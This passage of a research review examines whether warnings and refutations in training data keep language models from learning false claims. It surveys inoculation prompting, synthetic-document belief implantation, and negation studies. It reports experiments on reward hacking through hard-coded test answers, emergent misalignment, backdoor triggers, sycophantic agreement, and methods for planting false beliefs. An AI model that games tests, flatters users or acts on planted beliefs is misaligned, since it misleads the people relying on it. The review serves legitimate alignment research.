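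They estimated k by finetuning GPT-4.1 mini on responses that combined two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. The same model rated the results from 0 to 100 on eight traits. Across 32 combinations, k was consistently close to 1, though a little lower for the largest changes, so nearly all of what the model learned with the prompt carried over to the neutral context. The protection came from the bracketed term, which was small because the prompt had already brought out the unwanted trait and left little to learn.

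The method worked very well for playful and brief responses. A model inoculated against brevity kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The method failed for empathetic and playful responses, because asking for playfulness also brought out empathy, and the model learned neither.

### What the inoculation experiments found

Wichers and colleagues tested four more realistic settings. In one, Qwen-2-7B trained on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, a form of *reward hacking* (meeting the measure of success without doing the task). When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model hacked less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training. In the other three settings, Llama 3 8B learned to give restaurant reviews higher scores if they mentioned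 ambiance, Gemma 2B learned to agree with users about arithmetic, and Qwen-2-7B learned to write toxic replies to Reddit posts. Suitable prompts reduced all of these behaviours, while instructions unrelated to the behaviour were much less effective.

The theory implies that the best inoculation prompt is the one that most strongly elicits the behaviour before training. The correlation between how strongly prompts elicited the behaviour and how well they inoculated against it was 0.57 for both reward hacking in the Mixtral model and agreeing with users, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. The rule did not help with the Qwen model in the programming task, where none of the prompts elicited any hacking before training. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against excessive agreement, but was far less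 effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) during finetuning was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. A prompt about capitals instead of Spanish had the reverse effect.

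Tan and colleagues then tested the method on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the fault had no such effect. They also used the method against a backdoor, in which a particular token in the user's message triggers the bad behaviour. The prompt had to mention that an unusual token was the trigger, but it didn't need to name the token.

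In one experiment, they first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob." They then used that sentence to inoculate against Spanish, and it worked about as well as asking for Spanish outright. The same approach with "You are Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect. The words "You are Bob" have no natural connection with Spanish, so the prompt must have worked because the model had learned to associate it with Spanish. The label "myth" might likewise restrain learning to the extent that earlier training has taught the model what kind of text follows it.

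### The behaviour that remains behind the prompt

Inoculated models had still learned the unwanted behaviour in some form. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring it out fairly easily, including some with no instruction to misbehave. Several groups examined the problem in 2026.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, asked how much of the benefit of inoculation prompting came merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. They repeated seven of the earlier set-ups and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a remark about the planet Venus. In several cases, these prompts also suppressed the trained traits, sometimes as strongly as a real inoculation prompt, though not in the Spanish and capitals test. When they replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, the desired traits usually recovered,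 but the unwanted ones often did too. They conclude that genuine inoculation exists, but that part of the measured effect comes from the model tying everything it learns to a fixed piece of text.

The result with irrelevant prompts has a limit, however. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts that elicited the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebos did. Strong inoculation cut it from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

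Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can tie a behaviour only loosely to its prompt. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave Hitler's name as their own, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, and models trained with a different inoculation prompt showed the behaviour much less often under other prompts.

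They found the same pattern when they diluted bad data with good, which is the behavioural counterpart of adding plain true statements. GPT-4o trained on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a code template. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to a low *a* and a high *b*. The good data had corrected the misalignment in ordinary conversations but left much of it intact in contexts that resembled the bad data.

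Training a model to associate a behaviour with a special token doesn't necessarily confine the behaviour to prompts containing that token. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate risky behaviour with an invented "quarantine" token. Prompts without the token still increased misalignment if they contained similar cues, such as a mention of quarantine mode. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues try to narrow the trigger by changing the training mixture. Their method adds clean examples, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

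Inoculation can still be worth using. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking during production reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a later result that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking itself in reinforcement learning.

### From behaviours to factual claims

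The central mechanism, that a model learns less from predictable tokens, should transfer to myths because it comes from the loss and applies to false claims as much as to toxic replies. *New News* supports this for facts. The leakage probably transfers too, since a model may not separate contexts that look alike. A user's question phrased like a fact-check might bring out a myth that a neutral question would not.

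But a refuting frame is usually a poor inoculation prompt. An inoculation prompt asks for behaviour the model can already produce, while a refuting frame denies a claim the model may never have seen. Riché and colleagues tested inoculation on traits that a prompt could not elicit, including writing French in an invented cipher, and the prompts did not stop models from learning them. The researchers succeeded with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they first trained to produce the unwanted trait, then attached to the model during the main training and removed afterwards. An invented myth is like the cipher because no general warning can make a model produce its details, so the model still has to learn those details to predict them.

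The value of k doesn't transfer either. Wichers and colleagues measured it for broad traits of style, which can appear in almost any response. In the experiments on capitals, the share of facts that carried over from a statement to a list ranged from none to nearly all, depending on earlier training. For factual claims, k therefore seems likely to vary with the model, the wording and the question.

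Among the inoculation studies, the closest to a factual test uses a dataset that Dubiński and colleagues call Obvious Lies, made of trivia questions with confident wrong answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on these answers with a system prompt that asked for them. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated open-ended questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. These rates measure how far lying spread into general misconduct, but they don't show whether the model would repeat the false answers when asked the trivia questions normally. A model that lies on request may be pretending, whereas a test in *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests that models trained on documents asserting a false claim are not simply doing so.

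Answering a factual question well also takes more than avoiding a bad response. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* returns to the task in which users propose answers to arithmetic problems, with a new benchmark designed to rule out shortcuts. A good response there has to reject the user's false answer and supply the right one, and inoculation rarely produced such corrections. A model that stops repeating the ten-percent myth can fall back on the many accurate pages in its training data, but for an invented claim it may have only what the refutation taught it.

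## What happened when models were trained on documents labelled false?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* that warnings that a document was false did little to stop a large model from learning its claims, except when the claims were absurd. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true worked much better. Each document began with a warning and then presented a false claim as fact for a few hundred words, so these documents were not refutations.

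### Implanting a false claim

The method, *synthetic document finetuning*, is further training on many machine-written documents that all support one claim. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In one such world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F for cakes instead of the usual 350°F. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them.

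For each claim, the standard set had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web documents because a model trained only on the synthetic ones tended to bring up the claim when answering loosely related questions. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model that Meta released in 2024, on one claim at a time with the next-token loss.

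They used 24 false claims and sorted them by plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: conflicts with basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle: a technical falsehood that sounds plausible | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
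| False event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan before any tariffs took effect |

The simplest measure of belief was an open-ended question about the subject. A second model classified each answer as fitting the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. They also used multiple-choice questions and a harder test in which the model was given full descriptions of both versions and had to pick the one more likely to be true.

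Other tests checked whether the model applied the claim in related tasks. For the baking claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the model by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the claim, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

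When the documents carried no warnings, the trained model mostly behaved as if it believed their claims. It used the claims in practical tasks and usually defended them when challenged, though less reliably for the egregious ones. The model trained on a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

A comparison with role-play suggests that these models were doing more than pretending. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained copy to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but when told to scrutinize its own answers, it abandoned the claim much more readily than the trained models did. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that implanted beliefs can still turn out to be role-play or to depend on context. Researchers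 have to look for implanted beliefs with the same imperfect methods they use for any other belief.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed too. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. The probe could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The internal features it relied on included one that responded to conspiracy theories and one that responded to hypothetical scenarios. The probe may have picked up on surprise rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

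### Adding a warning

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the training documents. The shorter warning was one sentence at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarized the false claims and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings lowered the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones.

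When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability to recognize warnings during training, or uses it but learns the claims anyway. Either would be unsurprising, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, and the word "false" helps very little in predicting "450".

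To check whether the warnings were too easy to overlook, Slocum and colleagues compared a plain statement that the text was false with a line calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" and a preamble of several sentences listing the false parts. None of these reduced belief in claims other than the egregious ones. The Makebelievistan line is the closest these experiments came to testing a label on a work of fiction.

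They also tried conversations instead of documents, in case a chat model is less likely to learn false claims from its usual format. They computed the loss on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and put a notice that the content was false at the start of one or the other. The notice worked slightly better in the user's message, but again made a difference only to the egregious claims.

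In a separate test, the researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, the method used to teach it the false claims. The model still learned the claims just as thoroughly. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

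In one test, Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations with a system prompt that stated the false claims, called them false and required the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of documents.

| Text added during training | Training text | Belief in egregious claims | Belief in other claims |
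|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Documents | Lower | Little or no change |
| Warning that identified the false parts | Documents | Lower | Little or no change |
| Notice of falsity | Conversations | Lower | No change |
| False claims plus an instruction to pretend | Documents | Prevented | Lower on the hardest test, but not fully prevented |
| False claims plus an instruction to pretend | Conversations | Prevented | Prevented |

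### Role-play or less to learn?

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction to pretend changes what the model learns. A chat model can answer truthfully, as it usually does, or play a role. If the training text calls for a role, training may mostly change how the model plays it and leave its ordinary answers alone. A plain warning doesn't call for a role, so training changes the ordinary answers. This would also explain why the format mattered, since a conversation has an assistant who can play a role and a textbook chapter doesn't.

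A simpler explanation is that the system prompt contained the false claims, so the model could predict them in the conversation that followed and had less left to learn. This is the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues saw with invented news items, and inoculation prompting depends on the same effect.

One result counts against this second explanation, at least in its simplest form. The longer warning also summarized the false claims, yet it did little to stop models from learning the plausible ones. The preamble to the documents in the pretending test also contained the claims and gave only partial protection.

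But much depends on whether the loss covered the added text, which Slocum and colleagues don't specify in their description of these tests. If it covered the warning in the documents, the model was trained to predict the claims there. It would then have learned less from later repetitions in the document, but it would already have learned the claims from the warning. If they also left the system prompt out of the loss for the conversations, as is common, the model was never trained to predict the first statement of the claims. That would explain the difference between documents and conversations without role-play.

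Two further runs could separate the explanations. One would state the false claims in the system prompt without asking the model to pretend anything, and the other would ask it to pretend without stating the claims. The first should work if predictability protects the model, and the second should work if role-play does. The answer matters for refutations because they often state the myth early, in a headline or a "Claim:" line, but almost never ask anyone to pretend it is true.

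### Why the absurd claims were different

The pattern across grades may partly reflect how much training the models received. In a test that varied the number of documents and included no warnings, models usually began to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the subtle claims and the false events before the cutoff scored highly on direct questions, while scores for the egregious claims kept rising with more documents. The standard set had 40,000 documents, so a warning that halved each document's effect could have made models learn a plausible claim much more slowly without changing the final score.

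Another problem is that the events after the cutoff were so plausible that the model often gave the false version before any training, which left little room for the documents or the warnings to change its answers. The results therefore show only that any effect of the warnings was too small to matter after heavy training, not that warnings have no effect on plausible claims. Repeating the comparison with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would help show whether warnings slow the learning.

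Prior knowledge is another possible reason, since a model has seen thousands of accurate accounts of gravity but very little about an obscure committee vote. In support of this, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false options in multiple-choice questions before this training predicted well how strongly it would adopt the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. If this explanation is right, the ten-percent myth would behave like an egregious claim and an unfamiliar rumour like the plausible ones.

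### How the documents differed from a fact-check

A real debunking article explains why the claim is wrong and usually gives the right answer. The warnings in these experiments did neither. Each was a sentence of about 20 tokens, followed by about 500 tokens that supported the claim without correcting it. The model therefore had no correction to learn from. In a fact-check, the correction might partly offset the effect of training on the myth.

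Real fact-checks, like those in the Snopes collection, also quote a lot of material that favours the myth, so the difference is one of degree. In one respect the experiments were easier for the model than many fact-checks are, because the warning always came before the claim.

The amount and type of training were also unusual. Few obscure myths have even a hundred refutations, let alone 40,000. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a finished model rather than pretraining one, and the web documents they added were not about the claim, so they contained no competing account of it.

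A newer or larger model would not necessarily do better. Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. The documents in that comparison had no warnings, and all of the models are now old. Larger models are presumably better at spotting false documents, but the result suggests that this ability doesn't by itself make them less likely to learn from one.

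### True and false statements in the same data

If the refuting frame had no effect on training, a refutation would amount to a false statement next to a true one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what a model learns from such a mixture when neither version is marked as false. They paired well-known facts with plausible errors, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck, and wrote up both versions in formats including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, varying the share that were false.

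| Share of false statements in training | Share of answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

Typically, 25–35% of answers matched neither version, whatever the mixture of true and false statements. With equal numbers of each, the false version therefore made up roughly a third to a half of the answers that matched either version. Frequency alone would predict about half, so this result is roughly what frequency would produce with a modest advantage for what the models already knew.

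This suggests roughly what would happen if models learned nothing from words like "myth". A model trained on refutations that stated the myth and the fact equally often would give the myth in a substantial minority of its answers. Real refutations may repeat the myth more often than the fact, which would make the result worse, or spend most of their length on the evidence, which might make it better.

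Models kept giving the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then changed quickly, after about 1,000 steps in the all-false condition. A test that finds no effect after a short run could have stopped just before the change. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, which is hard to reconcile with Slocum and colleagues' finding that egregious claims were harder to instill. But the two groups were measuring slightly different things. Answering "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal gets a familiar fact wrong, but it doesn't conflict with the rest of science as a new law of gravity would.

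The training also worsened the models' commonsense reasoning. When asked to justify their wrong answers, the models gave coherent false explanations early in the all-false run, but later they repeated themselves or produced fragments. Churina and colleagues trained the models only on these statements, so the percentages come from models that were losing some of their general ability.

### Correcting the answer without correcting its use

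A refutation can also reach a model that has already learned the myth elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied what a later correction repairs. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies on the true versions. They then tested what the models answered and how well those answers supported a decision.

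The decision was which of eight city cards to pick in a game. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers, and it could still pick the right card if one answer was wrong. The model was never shown the board or told that it was playing a game.

Training on false statements affected the game much less than it affected direct answers. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but their answers led to the false capital's card in 2.7–21.3% of games. These game rates were 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than those of copies trained on true statements.

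Tian and Rizoiu's result looks very different from that of Slocum and colleagues, whose models readily applied implanted claims to practical tasks. The training texts probably explain much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used documents that spelled out the consequences of the claim. When Slocum and colleagues trained only on paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it much less in other contexts. So a refutation that quotes a myth in a single sentence should be less likely to implant a full belief than one that reproduces the believers' arguments at length.

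To test correction, Tian and Rizoiu gave one model 2,048 further updates on the true capitals. It then preferred the true capital again in 96.4–100% of comparisons. In the game, though, it chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A copy that received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4%.

The myth rarely remained, with only 25 of 825 boards ending with the false capital. On 696 boards, the model favoured the true capital in all five direct phrasings, but the game still went wrong because the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Training on one set of capitals and then on another had somehow damaged the model's ability to use either.

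The result comes from one model and three runs, whose results varied widely. The false statements also gave each country the capital of another country in the set, which may have caused more confusion than unrelated errors would. In a second version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements and added the false ones alongside them. This is closer to a refutation, which contains both. The damage was much smaller, with game accuracy falling from 88.8% before the correction to 82.7% after it.

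Leaving the false statements out of later training did not undo their effect. In one test, a model gave a false capital for 121 of 165 prompts before further training that didn't mention the countries concerned, and for 146 afterwards. A model that has learned a myth may therefore need to be trained on the correct fact.

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real piece of misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various matters and charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose. After training on the posts, a model generated 36 accounts of the fires, 15 of which reported arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, while others gave 13, 18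 or 133.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described the charges accurately never produced it, even with the wrong number. A test for whether refutations have taught a model a myth therefore has to check for the story as well as the exact figure. A correction that fixes the number but repeats the misleading phrase could leave the story in place.

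### Satire and retracted papers

Outside such training experiments, models have probably read false claims alongside signs that they shouldn't be taken at face value, for example in satire. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, uses satirical pairs of questions and answers. It puts each question to the model in earnest, and a second model checks whether the reply presents the joke as fact. The prompt doesn't hint that the source was a joke, so this is close to asking a plain question, although some of the questions contain an absurd premise. A failure wouldn't show where the error came from, because the model might have guessed, or learned the error from someone who missed the joke.

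Retracted research is a harder case because the label and the claim are often in different documents. A journal retracts a paper with a separate notice, while older copies may continue to circulate unmarked. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

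All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas guessing would have produced at most about one such agreement. They also very rarely described a sound paper as retracted, with 28 such errors among tens of thousands of answers based on titles and abstracts. So the models had learned something about some retractions, but a title and abstract were usually not enough to elicit it. Even when a model got the answer right, its explanation was usually wrong.

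The wording of the test may have made the models look worse than they were. The prompt asked them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies said no because that text contained no retraction notice. A model could have learned about a retraction and still answered this way. Thelwall also asked about the papers' status, not whether their findings were true, and a retracted paper can contain true findings. His earlier work suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when asked about a paper's subject. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one such example, in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answers confidently without allowing for a later retraction or revision.

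Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set also turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with the word "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the models recognized the retractions in eight of nine cases. They could identify a label in the text they were given, as Llama could with the warnings on the synthetic documents, but they seldom recalled one from training.

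## Can models learn that a refuting frame marks a claim as false?

Models can learn this to some extent. In one experiment, models learned less from statements that carried a mark of unreliability, although the loss on those statements was no different. But the marks were artificial and never misleading, and the effect was small. Many models also misread ordinary denials, and a model that understands a refutation in its prompt may still learn the false claim when it trains on a refutation.

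### Learning which tag to trust

The best case for refutations starts with Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on "definitions" that linked a made-up alias to a famous person. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a *tag*, a random string. There were two tags, one reliable and one unreliable.

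In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of aliases, along with separate questions and answers about them. The answers always matched a definition with the reliable tag, so if the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" described a queen. They never matched a definition with the unreliable tag, so if it linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" described somebody else.

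In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. When they then asked questions about these aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions more often if the definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*.

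Pretraining could teach a similar lesson about real refuting frames. Training data that includes "It is a myth that people use only ten percent of their brains" also includes textbooks and articles that agree with the correction. Over thousands of myths, a model could learn that a claim introduced as a myth is a poor predictor of what other documents say. A refutation of an unfamiliar claim would then work like a second-stage definition with the unreliable tag, and the model would learn the claim less strongly.

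How well a model learns that a label marks claims as false should depend on how consistently the label predicts falsehood. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them so heavily that it learned more from the few wrong definitions with the reliable tag than from the few right ones with the unreliable tag.

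This may help explain why citing famous institutions made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Accurate and fabricated reports both name famous institutions, so such a name is a much weaker signal than a tag that is never wrong. Words like "myth" and "false" should be better signals, though the explicit warnings in those experiments also made little difference for plausible claims.

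In a small additional test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained a model on definitions that used the real words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. Direct questions about who an alias was showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they had lived, showed no such advantage. This could mean that "not" affected only the direct answer, or that the model drew few inferences from either kind of statement.

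### Why the tag made a difference

Two definitions with the same loss can affect the answer differently if the tag changes the inner product between the gradients of the definition and the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this in a model that had completed only the first stage. For definitions the model had not yet trained on, the gradients were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag. The tag therefore changed how much training on a definition affected the answer, without changing the loss on the definition itself.

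They also tested whether the model stores each claim together with its tag and checks the tag before answering. They trained linear probes on its internal states as it processed a question about an alias. With the tag at the front of the definition, the probes could not tell which tag the alias had come with, or even whether it had come with a definition at all. The model had apparently not learned anything like "xyz is Cleopatra, according to an unreliable source". It had just learned the unreliable definitions less well. Applied to refutations, this would be a useful kind of protection, but it is not the same as knowing that a claim is false. (The probes did succeed when the alias came before the tag.)

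When the tag came after both the alias and the person's name, the difference between the tags disappeared on questions asking for the name and was smaller on other questions.

Several other results limit how far the finding extends, and all of the datasets were artificial. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for modern models. It shrank as the number of examples in each training batch increased, and effectively disappeared when a batch contained nearly the whole dataset, though the models also learned less overall in that case. Models still learned some of the content of the unreliable definitions, even in the first stage, when doing so made the answers harder to predict. In one test, models learned definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

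### False statements that occur together

A model could also come to represent truth and falsehood because doing so helps it predict text. If a page has stated a falsehood, its next statement may be more likely to be false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy model of how such a representation could form.

Each training example has four tokens, which are a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be an example, if each item were one token. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, random attributes replace both of them. The first pair therefore reveals whether to expect the correct attribute in the second. With many possible attributes, a model that uses this clue lowers its average loss on the last token by

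H(ρ) = − ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 nats if half the examples are true, but only 0.06 if 99% are.

Even with 99% true examples, a small one-layer model learned to use the clue. Training went through two phases:

1. **Memorization.** Within about 1,000 batches, the model had learned the correct attribute for each subject. It predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first was false.
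2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a direction appeared in the model's internal states that separated true contexts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false statement.

The second phase depends on the first because the model detects a falsehood by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorized. If they match, the two signals partly cancel and leave a small internal state. Normalization then scales all states to the same size, which amplifies what remains of the small state and makes the next prediction more confident. A mismatch leaves a larger state and a less certain prediction.

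Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences. They also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, and found that the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's internal states toward the "true" side made the correct answer more probable again.

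As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, they used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was presented as having happened. About 2% of the events were marked as certainly not having happened, and two of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But correctly reporting that an event didn't happen is telling the truth, so this evidence is about denied claims rather than lies. It applies better to debunking pages than to the general idea that false statements cluster.

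### What the toy model predicts for a page of myths

Suppose a web page debunks ten myths in a row. After the first few, a model with a truth direction should assign a higher probability to further false claims. The next myth is then less surprising, so training pushes the model less toward its wording. This could help a good deal with a well-known myth, since someone who has read three myths about the brain might guess that the ten-percent claim is coming.

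A refuting frame gives a model almost no protection against learning an obscure myth, just as a bare label gives it little. In the toy model with 512 possible attributes, knowing that a statement is false leaves each attribute with a probability of about 0.002. Training then pushes up the logit of the attribute that appears by 0.998, nearly the maximum.

A debunking page also alternates between myths and corrections, whereas each example in the toy model is entirely true or entirely false. A model that treated the whole page as false would give the corrections a lower probability, which might help it learn them. If the preceding myths cut the probability of a correct fact from 0.90 to 0.20, roughly the reduction in the Llama test, the training push toward that fact would rise from 0.10 to 0.80. A better predictor would learn which parts of the page are myths and which are corrections, and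 headings like "CLAIM" and "THE FACTS" make that easy.

The larger problem is that the toy model's "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. If a claim appears only in refutations, the model can learn the competing fact only from those refutations, which may repeat the myth more often than the correction. The model could then store the myth during the memorization phase and treat the correction as the mismatch during the truth-encoding phase. Real models have much more context, but a truth direction of this kind is most useful for claims that conflict with something the model has already learned. That fits the finding that warnings worked only for absurd claims.

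### Do models register the word "not"?

A refuting frame can only help if the model processes it correctly, and many models struggle with even simple negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added negations such as "not" or "never" to questions that a model could answer. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give some other city when asked what is *not* the capital. The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, averaged across several benchmarks. The rate was 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

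They then examined how four open models handle the questions successfully. In Gemma 3 12B, their main example, the negation has three effects on the later computation. Some attention heads (the units that move information between positions) draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons also promote a stock alternative, such as Paris. These neurons tend to promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model suppresses one answer and promotes a default rather than working out which answer to exclude and then choosing among the rest.

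The method fails when the suppression is too weak. One important attention head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, or when it was also their most likely alternative.

If models handle refutations in the same way, the denial would lower the myth's probability only while the negation is in the context. A plain question about the brain contains no "not", so nothing would trigger the suppression. This is conjecture, since Yoon and colleagues did not train models on denials of false claims. Their questions are also odd, with many right answers, and a model might take "not" for a mistake. Further training still helped a lot. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident of the original answer, and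 the share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks.

Judging whether a negated statement is true is closer to what a reader of a fact-check has to do. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. He compared *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained further as assistants. The scores below measure how well a model's answers separated true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means the model tended to get them the wrong way round.

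| Model | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less certain. But in every base model, a probe trained on negated statements perfectly separated the true ones from the false ones, so the models encoded the difference even though some didn't use it in their answers.

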